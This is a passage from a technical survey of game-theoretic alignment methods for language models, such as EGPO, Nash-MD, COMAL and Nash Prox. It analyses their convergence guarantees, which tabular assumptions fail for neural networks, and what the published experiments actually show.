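A KL penalty also makes an algorithm forget, because its pull toward the reference makes old win rates fade after about 1/(ητ) steps. Zhou and colleagues' EGPO combines this penalty with an extragradient step:

π′ₜ(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^(1−ητ) · μ(y)^(ητ) · exp(η · P(y ≻ πₜ))

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^(1−ητ) · μ(y)^(ητ) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π′ₜ)).

On its own, the trial step is mirror descent on the regularized game. The method simplifies a 2021 algorithm by Cen, Wei and Chi by using the symmetry of preference games to replace two policies with one.

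EGPO's main theorem covers tabular policies whose win rates are estimates with independent, zero-mean errors of variance about σ². If η is at most 1/(τ + 2n + 1) for n responses, then on average

KL(π_τ‖π_T) ≤ (1 − ητ)^T · KL(π_τ‖π₀) + 4σ² · log(3n)/τ.

With exact win rates, the last term disappears and the last iterate converges linearly to the regularized equilibrium.

Plain mirror descent on the regularized game does this too. Zhou and colleagues list only a 1/T rate for its average policy, but Liu and colleagues proved a linear last-iterate rate for small enough steps. EGPO's advantage is that its step size doesn't have to shrink with τ. In the running example with τ = 0.01 and η = 1, plain mirror descent moves away from the regularized equilibrium, while each EGPO step near that equilibrium reduces the divergence by about 6%.

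EGPO's theoretical guarantee can also be stronger than those for mirror descent. With three responses, τ = 0.01 and training that starts at μ, its theorem guarantees a divergence of at most 0.01 nats after about 6,000 steps, while the mirror descent bounds of Sokota and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues require about 21,000 and 85,000. These step counts overstate EGPO's advantage because each of its steps measures win rates twice. Its step-size limit also falls as the number of responses grows, and with 20 responses its bound is already worse than Sokota and colleagues'. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations of exact tabular policies, EGPO's lead over mirror descent was largest at τ = 0.01, and the two performed similarly at larger τ.

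EGPO's second theorem guarantees a duality gap of at most ε in the original game when τ is set in proportion to ε, assuming exact win rates and uniform reference and initial policies. In the running example, the contraction bound guarantees a gap of 0.01 after about 20,000 steps, while the average policy of the optimistic update is guaranteed to reach that gap after 440.

This result doesn't contradict the forgetfulness lower bound, because EGPO's penalty makes the algorithm forgetful. But each run converges to a regularized equilibrium, so a smaller gap requires a new run with a weaker penalty.

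### EGPO as a gradient step

Most of the methods so far define each update as the solution of a minimization problem, which a developer can solve only approximately with an inner loop. Zhou and colleagues show that for a tabular policy, an EGPO update is exactly one gradient step on an IPO-style loss. For an opponent ν, the loss is the average of

[log(π(y)/μ(y)) − log(π(y′)/μ(y′)) − (P(y ≻ ν) − P(y′ ≻ ν))/τ]²

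over pairs y, y′ chosen uniformly from all responses. Let θ(y) be the policy's parameter for response y, so that π(y) ∝ exp(θ(y)). The derivative with respect to θ(y) is

(4/n) · [θ(y) − log μ(y) − P(y ≻ ν)/τ] + constant.

A gradient step of size ητn/4 turns θ(y) into (1 − ητ) · θ(y) + ητ · log μ(y) + η · P(y ≻ ν), plus a constant that normalization removes. Setting ν = πₜ gives the trial step, and setting ν = π′ₜ gives the real step. Both gradients use the parameters of πₜ.

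A developer can replace each of the two win rates in the loss with a single verdict by sampling a response y″ from ν and asking the judge to compare both y and y′ with it. The gradient is still correct on average.

The equivalence depends on choosing y and y′ uniformly. If they come from the current policy, the derivative for each response is multiplied by a factor proportional to its probability, so training barely updates the responses the model rarely gives. This version is Online IPO, and Tiapkin and colleagues show that its sampled gradients match those of ordinary self-play policy gradient, apart from scaling and clipping.

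Nearly all the strings a language model could output are gibberish, and Tiapkin and colleagues call uniform sampling impractical. Zhou and colleagues approximate it by sampling from the current model at a temperature of 2, restricted to the ten most likely tokens at each position. This spreads the samples more widely, but they are still far from uniform. EGPO won its language-model comparisons with this approximation, which the theorem doesn't cover.

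### A dynamic with no memory

Forgetting doesn't have to come from a penalty. Zhang and Stella (2026), in *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks*, revive a model from evolutionary game theory, the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics, that responds only to the current win rates. Let m₊(y) be the margin of y against the current policy if y wins, and zero if it loses. Let S be the sum of m₊ over all responses. Then

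dπ(y)/dt = m₊(y) − S · π(y).

Every winning response gains probability in proportion to its margin, while all probabilities shrink by the same factor to keep their sum at one. Unlike in the replicator equation behind multiplicative weights, the gain is not also proportional to the response's current probability, so a response can return from exactly zero as soon as it wins.

Zhang and Stella track Γ, which is half the sum of m₊(y)² over all responses. In a preference game the interactions among the winning responses cancel, because what one gains against another, the other loses. This leaves dΓ/dt = −2SΓ. Since S is at least √(2Γ), Γ is at most 1/(2t²) and the duality gap is at most 2/t. This bound holds for every starting policy and for games with any number of responses, including the four-response game.

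The result is weaker for real steps. In the running example, a step with η = 1 moves the policy from (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) to (0.172, 0.430, 0.398) and lowers the duality gap from 0.28 to 0.24. Zhang and Stella's proof uses steps that shrink like t^(−2/3), and it gives a convergence rate of t^(−2/3) for Γ but only t^(−1/3) for the duality gap.

Noise adds a lasting error because a response that only ties will look like a winner about half the time, and the rule counts its apparent wins but ignores its apparent losses. Zhang and Stella prove that Γ eventually falls below (n − 1)√n · σ/2, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Guaranteeing a gap of 0.1 in a three-response game requires σ to be at most 0.0007, which takes about 480,000 verdicts per response at every step.

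They also tested the method with neural networks on small games. In a version of rock-paper-scissors whose payoffs drift over time, the method stayed closer to the moving equilibrium than replicator dynamics with a KL penalty. They did not test language models, which would rarely sample the vanished responses that this update is meant to bring back.

### When the judge gives one verdict at a time

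Zhang and Stella also warn that optimistic methods get worse with noisy feedback. A calculation near the equilibrium of the running example shows why. At each step, random errors in the win rates increase the divergence by an amount proportional to η². Without a penalty, a look-ahead update's pull toward the equilibrium is also proportional to η², so smaller steps don't reduce the remaining error. If each win rate is the average of 100 verdicts, the divergence settles at about 0.019 nats for any small η.

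With a penalty, the pull is proportional to η, so smaller steps do reduce the remaining error. At τ = 0.1, the error around the regularized equilibrium is about 0.0004 nats for η = 0.1 and a tenth of that for η = 0.01. The bound in EGPO's theorem is much looser. With 100 verdicts per win rate, its noise term is 0.22 nats, more than the 0.10 nats between the starting policy and the regularized equilibrium. Reducing that term to 0.01 nats would require about 2,200 verdicts per response for each half of each step.

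All of these estimates assume that the judge evaluates every response at every step. Under bandit feedback, each round reveals only one verdict between two sampled responses. Zhang (2026) compares last-iterate guarantees for this setting in *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions*. The table shows how many comparisons each guarantee requires for a gap of 0.1 with ten responses, ignoring constants and logarithms.

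| Can players see the opponent's response? | Gap after t comparisons | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| No | √n · t^(−1/8) | 10^12 |
| No | (n/t)^(1/5) | 10^6 |
| No | n² · t^(−1/4) | 10^12 |
| Yes | n²/√t | 10^6 |
| Yes | √(n/t) | 1,000 |

The (n/t)^(1/5) rate comes from the averaging method of Cai, Luo and colleagues described earlier. The last row is Zhang's own result, which matches the best possible rate for general games up to logarithmic factors. Preference training falls under the "yes" rows because the developer can record both responses in every comparison.

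Zhang's algorithm works in phases, each of which halves the guaranteed gap. The players keep auxiliary policies that are updated from the verdicts, but play a weighted average of these policies and the policy from the end of the previous phase. The auxiliary policies get less weight when they favor responses that the played policies rarely give, since the win rates of those responses are the hardest to estimate.

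The constants in the guarantee are large. For three responses and 95% confidence, the first phase takes at least 8.7 million comparisons and only lowers the guaranteed gap from 2 to 1. That bound is uninformative because no preference game has a gap above 1. The policy in the guarantee is also a running average, which has the drawbacks for language models described earlier.

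## Which assumptions of the proofs fail for neural networks?

Most of the guarantees so far are for tabular policies, and a language model violates at least six of their assumptions. Some of these violations only make a theorem's convergence rate useless, while others mean the theorem no longer applies.

| Assumption | Results that depend on it |
|---|---|
| A free parameter for every response | nearly every theorem so far, apart from those of Tiapkin and colleagues |
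| An exact solution of each update | Nash-MD, INPO, SPPO, ONPO, MPO, COMAL |
| Uniform sampling of responses | EGPO as a gradient step, and the optimistic update as Chen and colleagues implement it |
| A full-support equilibrium | COMAL's limit theorem, and the linear rates of Chen and colleagues and of Lazarsfeld and colleagues |
| A small number of responses | EGPO's step size, and Chen and colleagues' burn-in bound |
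| Small steps | the contraction bounds for mirror descent, and most look-ahead theorems |

### Shared weights

The proofs assume that a policy can be any probability distribution over responses. Against a fixed opponent, the win rate is linear in those probabilities and the KL penalty is convex, so every update has a single best solution. A network can produce only some of these distributions, because each parameter affects many responses at once. Its win rate is also neither convex nor concave in the parameters. Tiapkin and colleagues call this the main challenge of the neural setting, since without further assumptions training is not guaranteed to find the best policy.

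A policy with a single parameter θ shows what can go wrong in the running example. It gives a, b and c probabilities proportional to e^θ, 1 and e^−θ, so it is uniform at θ = 0, favors a when θ is large and c when θ is very negative. This type of policy is called log-linear, and Zhou and colleagues name it as a natural next case for the theory.

Gradient self-play changes θ in whichever direction raises the win rate against a copy of the current policy. With Z = e^θ + 1 + e^−θ, the slope of that win rate is

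(0.6 − 0.4 · (e^θ + e^−θ)) / Z².

Since e^θ + e^−θ is never below 2, the slope is always negative and θ falls forever. Training therefore converges to always answering c, which loses 80% of comparisons to a, although the same one-parameter policy can give a almost every time. Every policy in this family loses to one with a slightly smaller θ, so the family contains no equilibrium. Von Neumann's theorem doesn't guarantee one here because a mixture of two policies in the family usually lies outside it.

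A KL penalty stops the drift but doesn't make the outcome unique. With a uniform reference and τ = 0.1, the slope is zero at θ ≈ −0.46, −1.61 and −3.28. Training that starts at the reference ends at −0.46, where c has probability 49%. Training that starts from a policy where c has probability 87% ends at −3.28, where c has probability 96%. With a tabular policy, both runs would reach the same regularized equilibrium π_τ.

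A model with one parameter for three responses is an extreme case. A large network has much more freedom and may behave almost like a table on the responses in its training data, but the tabular theorems don't establish how closely it must match a table for their conclusions to hold.

### A few gradient steps instead of an exact update

Most methods only approximate each theoretical update with an inner loop of gradient steps. In Liu and colleagues' runs, each iteration made three passes over about 10,000 prompts with a batch size of 32, or about 940 steps.

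Zhou and colleagues argue that errors from unfinished minimizations accumulate and affect the final convergence. How much they accumulate depends on the penalty weight τ. At the largest step size allowed by Liu and colleagues' contraction theorem, about 2τ for small τ, the divergence from π_τ shrinks by a fraction of about τ² per step. If each unfinished minimization adds e nats, the divergence settles at around e/τ². An error of 0.001 nats per step would leave 0.1 nats at τ = 0.1 but 10 nats at τ = 0.01. Without a penalty, mirror descent has no such contraction to offset the errors.

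Stopping early isn't always an error, though. If a tabular policy minimizes the IPO loss on uniformly sampled responses, each gradient step moves every log-probability the same fraction of the way to its target, so stopping early gives exactly a mirror descent step with a smaller η. If the responses are sampled from the policy itself, common responses approach their targets faster than rare ones, and the result no longer matches any mirror descent step.

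Chen and colleagues compared methods on synthetic games with 10 responses for tabular policies and 100 for neural ones. SPPO, MPO and ONPO all failed to converge with ten inner steps per update, even after an extensive search over settings. These methods already took 3 to 10 times as long as those that need one gradient step per update, so adding inner steps wasn't practical. Chen and colleagues suggest that too few inner steps caused the failures, but didn't confirm this with longer inner loops.

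EGPO and the optimistic update avoid the inner loop. But EGPO's theorem for noisy updates assumes that each response's error is independent of the others and zero on average. A neural network uses the same weights for all responses, so a misleading verdict about one response also changes the probabilities of similar responses, and the errors aren't independent.

### Uniform sampling

EGPO's gradient step requires uniformly sampled responses. Zhou and colleagues imitate this by sampling at temperature 2 from the ten most likely tokens at each position. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this method can produce only 10^100 of the roughly 10^470 possible 100-token responses. They restrict sampling deliberately because they want only meaningful responses.

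Sampling is also far from uniform among the remaining responses. A temperature of 2 roughly halves differences in log-probability, so a response that is e^50 times as likely as another at temperature 1 is still about e^25, or 70 billion, times as likely.

If both responses come from a fixed non-uniform distribution s, training updates each response y at n·s(y) times the speed that the theorem assumes. The target is still π_τ, because the gradient is still zero there, provided s gives every response some probability.

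However, training may no longer converge to that target. In the running example with uniform sampling, small enough gradient steps converge near π_τ for any positive τ. If the comparisons instead include a, b and c with fixed probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, then by the same calculation small steps spiral outward unless τ is above about 0.01. EGPO's sampling distribution is harder to analyze because it changes with the model.

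### A full-support equilibrium

COMAL's limit theorem and Chen and colleagues' linear rate both require an equilibrium that gives every available response positive probability. Brandl showed that such equilibria are rare in random games. This is because every response must tie with such an equilibrium, which for n responses gives n linear equations in their probabilities. The coefficients are the margins between pairs of responses, and the margin of y over y′ is the negative of the margin of y′ over y.

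When n is even, a random table with this symmetry almost surely has an inverse, so the equations' only solution is all zeros. When n is odd, there is one solution up to scale, and under Brandl's symmetry condition all 2^n patterns of signs for its entries are equally likely. Only the all-positive and all-negative patterns give a valid policy, so the probability of getting one is 2/2^n.

The full-support assumption also fails for language, even though language is not a random game. Gibberish is enough to rule out full support, and so are much smaller flaws. Suppose adding a spelling mistake to a good answer makes people slightly less likely to prefer it, whatever they compare it with. The misspelled copy then has a lower win rate than the original against every policy, so the two can't both tie with an equilibrium, as full support would require. One such pair is enough to rule out full support,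 and every prompt has very many. A language model gives all of these misspelled answers some probability, so they count as available in COMAL's theorem.

Chen and colleagues built their test games to satisfy the assumption by choosing m random policies and constructing payoffs that make all of them equilibria. They note that the assumption can fail when m = 0, and it almost surely does, because both of their game sizes, 10 and 100, are even. They still report linear convergence for tabular policies on all their matrices, which fits the theorem of Wei and colleagues for games with a unique equilibrium.

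For the optimistic update, the assumption affects how fast training converges more than whether it converges, since Orabona's theorem holds without it. According to Chen and colleagues, the number of steps a rare response needs to recover once it starts to win is proportional to its negative log-probability divided by its margin. At η = 0.5, a response with probability e^−100 and a margin of 0.1 needs about 2,000 steps. If the equilibrium excludes the response, its log-probability falls without limit, so their argument can't bound the recovery time.

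### The number of responses

Some of the bounds depend heavily on the number of responses n. The table shows the number of steps after which two theorems guarantee that the divergence from π_τ has fallen by a factor of 1,000, at τ = 0.1 and with the largest step size each allows. The last column is the factor n²/ε⁶ in Chen and colleagues' bound on the burn-in phase of the optimistic update, where ε is the smallest probability in the equilibrium. Since ε is at most 1/n, this factor is at least n⁸.

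| Responses | Mirror descent with a KL penalty | EGPO | Burn-in factor n⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 702 | 487 | 6,561 |
| 100 | 702 | about 13,900 | 10^16 |
| 1,000,000 | 702 | 138 million | 10^48 |

Liu and colleagues' bound for mirror descent doesn't depend on n because the proof measures movement by the total change in probability, which never exceeds 2. The starting divergence doesn't grow with n either, since it is at most 1/(2τ) when training starts at the reference.

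The other two columns probably reflect limits of the proofs more than limits of the algorithms. EGPO converges on the running example at η = 1, seven times the step size its theorem allows. Chen and colleagues say they don't believe their bounds are tight. But until someone improves the bounds, neither theorem gives a useful guarantee for a game with as many possible responses as language has.

The mirror descent column also leaves out the work done in each step. An exact step needs the win rate of every response, so the number of steps can be independent of n only because the work per step grows with n. A language model estimates win rates only for the responses it samples and relies on shared weights for the rest.

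### Step size

Liu and colleagues trained their language models with steps far larger than their contraction theorem allows. With the weaker of their two INPO penalties, which they also used at the start of their COMAL runs, η is 500 and ητ is 1/3. The theorem's limit on η is then about 0.0013, so the steps are about 375,000 times too large. η and τ mean the same thing in the theorem and in the experiments, because the exact minimizer of the INPO loss is the mirror descent step with that η and τ.

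Staying within the theorem's limit is sufficient but not necessary for convergence, so exceeding it doesn't prove that training diverges. Near π_τ, an exact step multiplies the divergence by (1 − ητ)² + η²ω², where ω is the speed at which the policy rotates around the equilibrium. With ητ = 1/3 and η = 500, the divergence shrinks only if ω is less than about 0.0015. In the running example, ω is 140 times larger. Exact steps of this size would therefore converge only on prompts with almost no cycle in their preferences.

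But these runs almost certainly didn't take exact steps. With η = 500, the loss pushes the winner's log-ratio toward 250 nats above the loser's in every comparison, and about 940 small gradient steps may not come close to that. The reported η sets the regression target, not how far the model moved, so neither the theorem nor the local calculation shows whether the runs were stable.

### Self-play with ordinary gradient steps

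Tiapkin and colleagues make the main attempt to prove convergence for a policy with parameters θ. They start from the simplest method, in which the model plays against a copy of itself and takes an ordinary gradient step with learning rate η to improve its penalized win rate.

For each prompt, the model draws two responses y and y′, and the judge returns p = 1 if y wins and p = 0 otherwise. Let Δ be log(π(y)/μ(y)) minus log(π(y′)/μ(y′)). The sampled gradient of the quantity to minimize is

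(∇log π(y) − ∇log π(y′)) · (τΔ − (p − 1/2)).

Each response serves as the baseline for the other, which reduces noise. The Online IPO loss for the same pair is (Δ − (p − 1/2)/τ)², and its gradient is the same expression times 2/τ. Any theorem about one method therefore applies to the other. The printed loss uses the target p/(2τ), which matches only if the verdict is +1 or −1. The theorems use a version that clips the second factor, because the log-ratios in Δ can be very large.

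Tiapkin and colleagues assume five conditions instead of a tabular policy. As in Ye and colleagues' work, a policy's shortfall is 1/2 minus its worst-case payoff in the regularized game.

- Moving the parameters by a distance d changes the response probabilities by at most G·d in total.
- The slope of the objective changes by at most L per unit of distance.
- The squared slope, plus a slack ε, is at least 2m times the shortfall.
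- After each step, a correction such as clipping may adjust the parameters, but it never increases the shortfall.
- The sampled gradient has limited bias, and its noise shrinks as the batch grows.

The condition on the squared slope, known as the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, replaces convexity. It rules out flat spots where training would stop although some opponent can still exploit the policy. The slack ε allows for a network that can't represent the best reply. The one-parameter policy needs this slack because at θ ≈ −3.28 the slope is zero, but the best opponent still gains about 0.27 in the regularized game.

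With exact gradients, the conditions imply that the shortfall shrinks by a constant factor per step until it reaches about 1.5ε/m. Tiapkin and colleagues show that the conditions hold for tabular policies and for networks in which every direction of parameter change alters the policy by at least some minimum amount.

Language models generally don't meet this last requirement. Tiapkin and colleagues trained theirs with LoRA, which adds a product of two small matrices to each of the model's large ones. Doubling one small matrix and halving the other leaves the model unchanged, so some directions of parameter change have no effect on it. The theorem extends beyond tables, but it doesn't cover their own language-model setup.

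### The condition on τ

The convergence theorem also requires τ·m ≥ G². Tiapkin and colleagues explain that this condition keeps each player's best reply from changing too much when the opponent changes strategy.

For a tabular policy with no slack, we can check how strong the requirement is. The smallest valid G² is 1/2, which comes from a policy that splits its probability equally between two responses. The slope for each response is proportional to its probability, and near π_τ this limits m to at most τ times the second-smallest probability in π_τ. That probability is at most 1/(n − 1), so the condition can hold only if

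τ ≥ √((n − 1)/2).

The theorem requires a penalty τ of at least 1 for three responses and about 7 for a hundred. Since win rates lie between 0 and 1, τ = 1 prevents any response from becoming more than e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as under the reference, and τ = 7 limits the increase to 15%. For tabular policies, the theorem therefore guarantees convergence only when the penalty lets training change the policy very little.

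The proof relies on this condition, but a tabular policy that starts near the equilibrium converges to it for any positive τ if the steps are small enough and the gradients are exact. The preference part of a small gradient step there only rotates the parameter vector around the solution, while the penalty part always shrinks its distance to the solution. In the running example with τ = 0.1 and η = 1, each step near π_τ cuts the squared distance by about 6%, although the theorem would require τ to be at least 1.

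The proof needs the condition because it requires the shortfall to fall at every step. But a policy can spiral toward the equilibrium while its shortfall rises for a while. In their experiment on a synthetic game with a neural network policy, the shortfall of every baseline method rose and fell during training. They call this a direct demonstration that the condition is necessary, but temporary rises are also compatible with convergence. However, the local calculation doesn't cover shared weights, so it can't rule out a real instability in networks.

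### Growing batches

With sampled verdicts, the theorem requires a learning rate that falls like 1/t and a batch size that grows in proportion to t. Ignoring logarithms and constants, reaching a shortfall of δ takes about 1/δ updates and 1/δ² comparisons for a tabular policy, and about 1/δ² updates and 1/δ⁴ comparisons for networks that meet the conditions above. At δ = 0.01, that is 100 updates and 10,000 comparisons for the tabular policy, and 10,000 updates and 100 million comparisons for the network. Under a stronger assumption about the reference model, the network needs only about as many updates and comparisons as the tabular policy.

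In ordinary training, noise in the gradient adds an error proportional to η² at each step, where η is the learning rate, so shrinking η is enough to remove it. Here each noisy step also changes the opponent, which changes the best reply. The proof bounds this effect by a term proportional to η, which shrinking η alone can't remove. Increasing the batch size over time reduces the noise itself toward zero.

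The growing batch seems to be a technical artifact near the equilibrium of a tabular policy, although Tiapkin and colleagues write that it is "not merely a technical artifact". The bound uses only the size of the noise, but sampling errors point in random directions and cancel on average. Their remaining effect is proportional to η², while the pull of the penalty is proportional to η, so a smaller learning rate reduces the final error at a fixed batch size. Training runs normally use a fixed batch, as Liu and colleagues did, so the theorem doesn't apply to them as stated. But the fixed batch is probably a less serious departure from the theorem's assumptions than the shared weights.

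### A second penalty to satisfy the condition

To remove the minimum on τ, Tiapkin and colleagues put the gradient steps inside a proximal point loop. Each round k keeps the penalty τ toward the reference μ and adds a second penalty, of strength τ′, toward the policy πₖ from the end of the previous round. The two penalties act like a single one of strength τ + τ′ toward the geometric mixture

μ(y)^(τ/(τ+τ′)) · πₖ(y)^(τ′/(τ+τ′)),

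after normalization. A large enough τ′ makes each round satisfy the stability condition, even if τ itself is small. Unlike COMAL, the loop keeps the original penalty in place, so it converges to π_τ and not to the equilibrium of the original game.

If every round ends close enough to its own solution,

KL(π_τ‖πₖ) ≤ (1 + τ/(2τ′))^(−k) · KL(π_τ‖π₀) + 2r/τ².

Here r measures how far the rounds are from an exact solution, where every response has the same win rate after subtracting both penalties. It is the largest deviation from a common value over all responses, squared and averaged over prompts.

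A stronger second penalty makes each round easier to solve but slows progress between rounds. With τ = 0.1 and τ′ = 1, the bound shrinks by 5% per round, so reducing the first term by a factor of 1,000 takes 142 rounds. For a tabular policy with 100 responses, the calculation above requires τ′ to be at least 6.9, which raises the number of rounds to about 960. The paper says the number of rounds is constant up to logarithmic factors, but that constant depends on τ′/τ and can be large.

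The accuracy requirement is also strict. To keep the last term at 0.01 nats with τ = 0.1, r must be at most 0.00005. On a typical prompt, every response's penalized win rate must then be within about 0.7 percentage points of the common value, even if the model never samples that response. A developer can't check this for a language model, so Tiapkin and colleagues assume that a small slope in the parameters implies a small deviation for every response. They verify the assumption for the same two kinds of policy as before.

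### Nash Prox

Nash Prox is the version that Tiapkin and colleagues run on language models. It changes Online IPO by replacing the reference in the loss with the geometric mixture of μ and a target model, and τ with τ + τ′. The loss needs only each model's log-probabilities for the sampled responses, so Nash Prox, unlike Nash-MD, never has to sample from the mixture.

The target model replaces the policy from the previous round. Instead of copying the current model at the end of each round, Nash Prox updates the target's parameters after every gradient step:

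θ_target ← (1 − κ) · θ_target + κ · θ.

A target with a fixed κ corresponds to rounds of about 1/κ steps. Tiapkin and colleagues found it better to lower κ during training, and in their synthetic game they used κₜ = 1/(0.3t + 1) with τ′ = 10τ. At step t of this schedule, the models in the average have a mean age of about 0.23t steps. If 1/κ steps count as a round, the first 1,000 steps contain only about 19 rounds. Even if each round is solved exactly, 19 rounds with τ′ = 10τ are guaranteed to reduce the divergence by a factor of only about 2.5.

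Tiapkin and colleagues' theorem for the parameterized setting covers a version of Nash Prox with separate rounds, growing batches and a correction after each step. They conclude that Nash Prox keeps its guarantees in this setting, but the algorithm they tested on language models has no separate rounds. It also averages parameters, which isn't the same as averaging policies, as Munos and colleagues noted about Nash-EMA. It won more comparisons than Online IPO in those tests, but no convergence theorem covers it.

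## Do language-model experiments show that the final model converges?

In experiments with Nash-MD, MPO, COMAL, EGPO and ONPO, the final model nearly always beats the starting model and often beats models trained by other methods. Convergence is a stronger claim, because it requires that the model has stopped changing and that no rival beats it more than half the time, apart from the margin a KL penalty allows. The published results test both properties only indirectly.

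### Models, data and judges

| Method | Model being trained | Judge during training | Judge for the reported results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | T5X-L | T5X-XL preference model | the same model, and PaLM 2 Large |
| MPO | Gemma-2B, Llama-3-8B | preference models fitted to public data | cost models and GPT-4o for Gemma, benchmarks for Llama |
| COMAL | Qwen2-1.5B | Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B | the same model |
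| EGPO | Gemma-2-2B | a classifier built from Gemma-2-2B | the same classifier |
| ONPO | Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B | an 8B preference model | GPT-4, and academic benchmarks |

Munos and colleagues trained a model for 10,000 gradient steps to summarize Reddit posts, with τ = 0.008 and a preference model fitted to about 93,000 comparisons. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma-2B for three rounds of self-play on safety prompts and Llama-3-8B for four rounds on 30,000 general prompts. Liu and colleagues ran up to 42 iterations of about 10,000 instructions each. Zhou and colleagues trained for ten epochs (passes over the data) on a safety dataset, with τ = 0.1 and responses of at most 64 tokens.

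Chen and colleagues ran their neural experiments on synthetic games, not a language model. Nash Prox beat Online IPO in language-model tests, but beating one other method doesn't show how close a model is to an equilibrium.

The theory doesn't cover how training pairs are selected for two of the methods, COMAL and ONPO. For COMAL, Liu and colleagues sample five responses per instruction and train on the best and the worst. Zhang and colleagues do the same with eight responses for ONPO. The derivation that turns their loss into a mirror descent step assumes that both responses are random draws from the current policy, so these runs would depart from the theory even if training minimized the loss perfectly.

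### Does the model hold its level until the end?

Zhou and colleagues report the win rate against the reference model after every epoch. In this table, "mirror descent" means the version for the regularized game.

| Epoch | EGPO | Nash-MD | Mirror descent | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% | 56.7% | 55.5% | 57.7% |
| 5 | 76.9% | 69.8% | 70.1% | 58.0% |
| 6 | 76.4% | 70.8% | 72.8% | 58.5% |
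| 7 | 75.7% | 72.1% | 70.2% | 71.9% |
| 8 | 77.4% | 72.8% | 71.8% | 70.2% |
| 10 | 75.2% | 72.9% | 70.7% | 66.3% |

EGPO climbs quickly and then stays between 75% and 77%, which is consistent with convergence. With 1,000 pairs of responses to 100 prompts, the sampling error is roughly three points, so the later fluctuations mean little. MPO barely improves for six epochs, jumps by 13 points, then loses almost six. A reset of the reference model might explain the jump, but a converged policy would not decline afterward.

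The flat curves are weak evidence of convergence, though, because the learning rate decays during training. Any method slows down toward the end of such a schedule, whether or not it is near an equilibrium. A better test would keep the learning rate fixed for a few more epochs and check whether the policy stays the same.

The COMAL runs are longer. Liu and colleagues report win rates for the best and last checkpoints of each run. The next table averages these win rates over three fixed opponents: the model before preference training, a DPO model and an IPO model.

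| Method | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative IPO | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| INPO, weaker penalty | 68.8% | 63.2% |
| INPO, stronger penalty | 71.6% | 65.0% |
| COMAL | 71.3% | 69.2% |

INPO is supposed to converge to the regularized equilibrium, but its win rate falls about six points between its best checkpoint and its last. Liu and colleagues suspect that it "has started to converge and/or overfit". Convergence is the less likely explanation, since a converged policy would keep its win rate. Some of the drop may come from selection, because the best of many noisy checkpoints tends to look better than it is. COMAL loses only two points, so it was more stable in this run. Iterative IPO, which spirals outward in theory, has identical figures for its best and last checkpoints, so they are apparently the same checkpoint, although it may have trained for fewer iterations.

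In the MPO experiments on Gemma-2B, the gains shrank each round. A separate cost model, which gives lower scores to safer responses, scored the model 6.4 before preference training and −3.8, −9.0 and −11.4 after the three rounds. Each improvement was about half the previous one. On a second dataset, the improvements were 6.4, 5.8 and 3.0 points. Shrinking gains are consistent with convergence, but the cost model gives each response a single score, so a cycle among equally safe responses wouldn't change the scores.

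For Nash-EMA, Munos and colleagues compared the last network with one whose parameters were a moving average, at each of two settings. With β = 0.999, which averages over roughly the last 1,000 steps, the averaged network won 48% of comparisons according to PaLM 2 Large, which is within sampling error (2.3 points) of an even split. With β = 0.9995, or roughly 2,000 steps, it won 66%. The longer average may have won because training cycles and averaging over a cycle helps, or equally because averaging parameters removes noise. These results don't distinguish the two explanations. All four networks lost to the best Nash-MD model.

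### Do the methods with better guarantees win?

In the Nash-MD experiments, the opponent is a mixture of the current policy and the reference. A mixing weight of 0 is self-play with a KL penalty, and a weight of 1 trains a best response to the starting model, meaning a policy trained only to beat it. These are the win rates according to PaLM 2 Large:

| Mixing weight | Against self-play | Against the best response | Against RLHF |
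|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 78.9% | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 59.2% | 83.7% | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 50.4% | 80.4% | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 54.5% | 81.3% | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 49.9% | 83.9% | 50.1% |
| 0.75 | 31.0% | 65.8% | 28.4% |
| 1 | 21.1% | 50.0% | 14.8% |

Munos and colleagues conclude that weights from 0.125 to 0.375 do better than either extreme. The advantage is large over the best response, but over self-play it is clear only at 0.125 and 0.375, since 50.4% at 0.25 is a tie. The results don't vary smoothly with the weight, which suggests that differences between individual runs are about as large as the effect of the weight. With only one model per setting, the experiment can't separate the effect of the weight from differences between runs.

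A win for the mixture wouldn't show that it is closer to π_τ. In the gradient version that Munos and colleagues ran, the policy stops changing when it is the best reply to its opponent in the regularized game. Under pure self-play, the opponent is the policy itself, so the policy stops changing exactly at π_τ. With a fixed positive mixing weight, the opponent is the mixture, so the policy stops changing at a slightly different point.

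The training judge's table allows a more direct test of convergence. It reports payoffs in the regularized game, where π_τ gets at least 50% against every rival. The self-play model gets 45.3% against the model with weight 0.125, and the sampling error is at most 3.2 points, so self-play had not reached π_τ after 10,000 steps. The model with weight 0.125 beat all 13 other models, so it passes the same test, but 13 models are a tiny sample of the possible rivals.

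Liu and colleagues emphasize that COMAL's best checkpoint wins more than half of its comparisons against every other method's best checkpoint, but its lead over the closest rival is within sampling error. It beats that rival, INPO with the weaker penalty, 51.3% of the time. The reported percentages fit 805 prompts, the size that Zhang and colleagues give for the AlpacaEval benchmark, so 51.3% is 413 wins out of 805. The margin of error is about 3.5 points, and two equally good models would land at least 1.3 points from an even split nearly half of the time.

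The comparison of last checkpoints is more convincing. COMAL wins 56.8% against the same INPO run and 58.4% against the one with the stronger penalty, both well outside the sampling error. This supports the claim that COMAL is more stable, but the experiment doesn't show why. COMAL shares its first 12 iterations with INPO. Once INPO's progress had stalled, Liu and colleagues updated the reference model and also raised 1/η from 0.002 to 0.01. Because ητ stayed at 1/3, this second change made the penalty five times stronger and the target step five times smaller. An INPO run with only the second change would show how much the new reference contributed.

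The MPO ablation, which keeps the reference fixed throughout training, has a similar problem. Wang and colleagues found that this version did clearly worse, which they say confirms that it converges only to the regularized equilibrium. But a fixed reference also keeps the model close to its unsafe starting point. On a safety test, a model that can move further away will score better even if neither version has converged.

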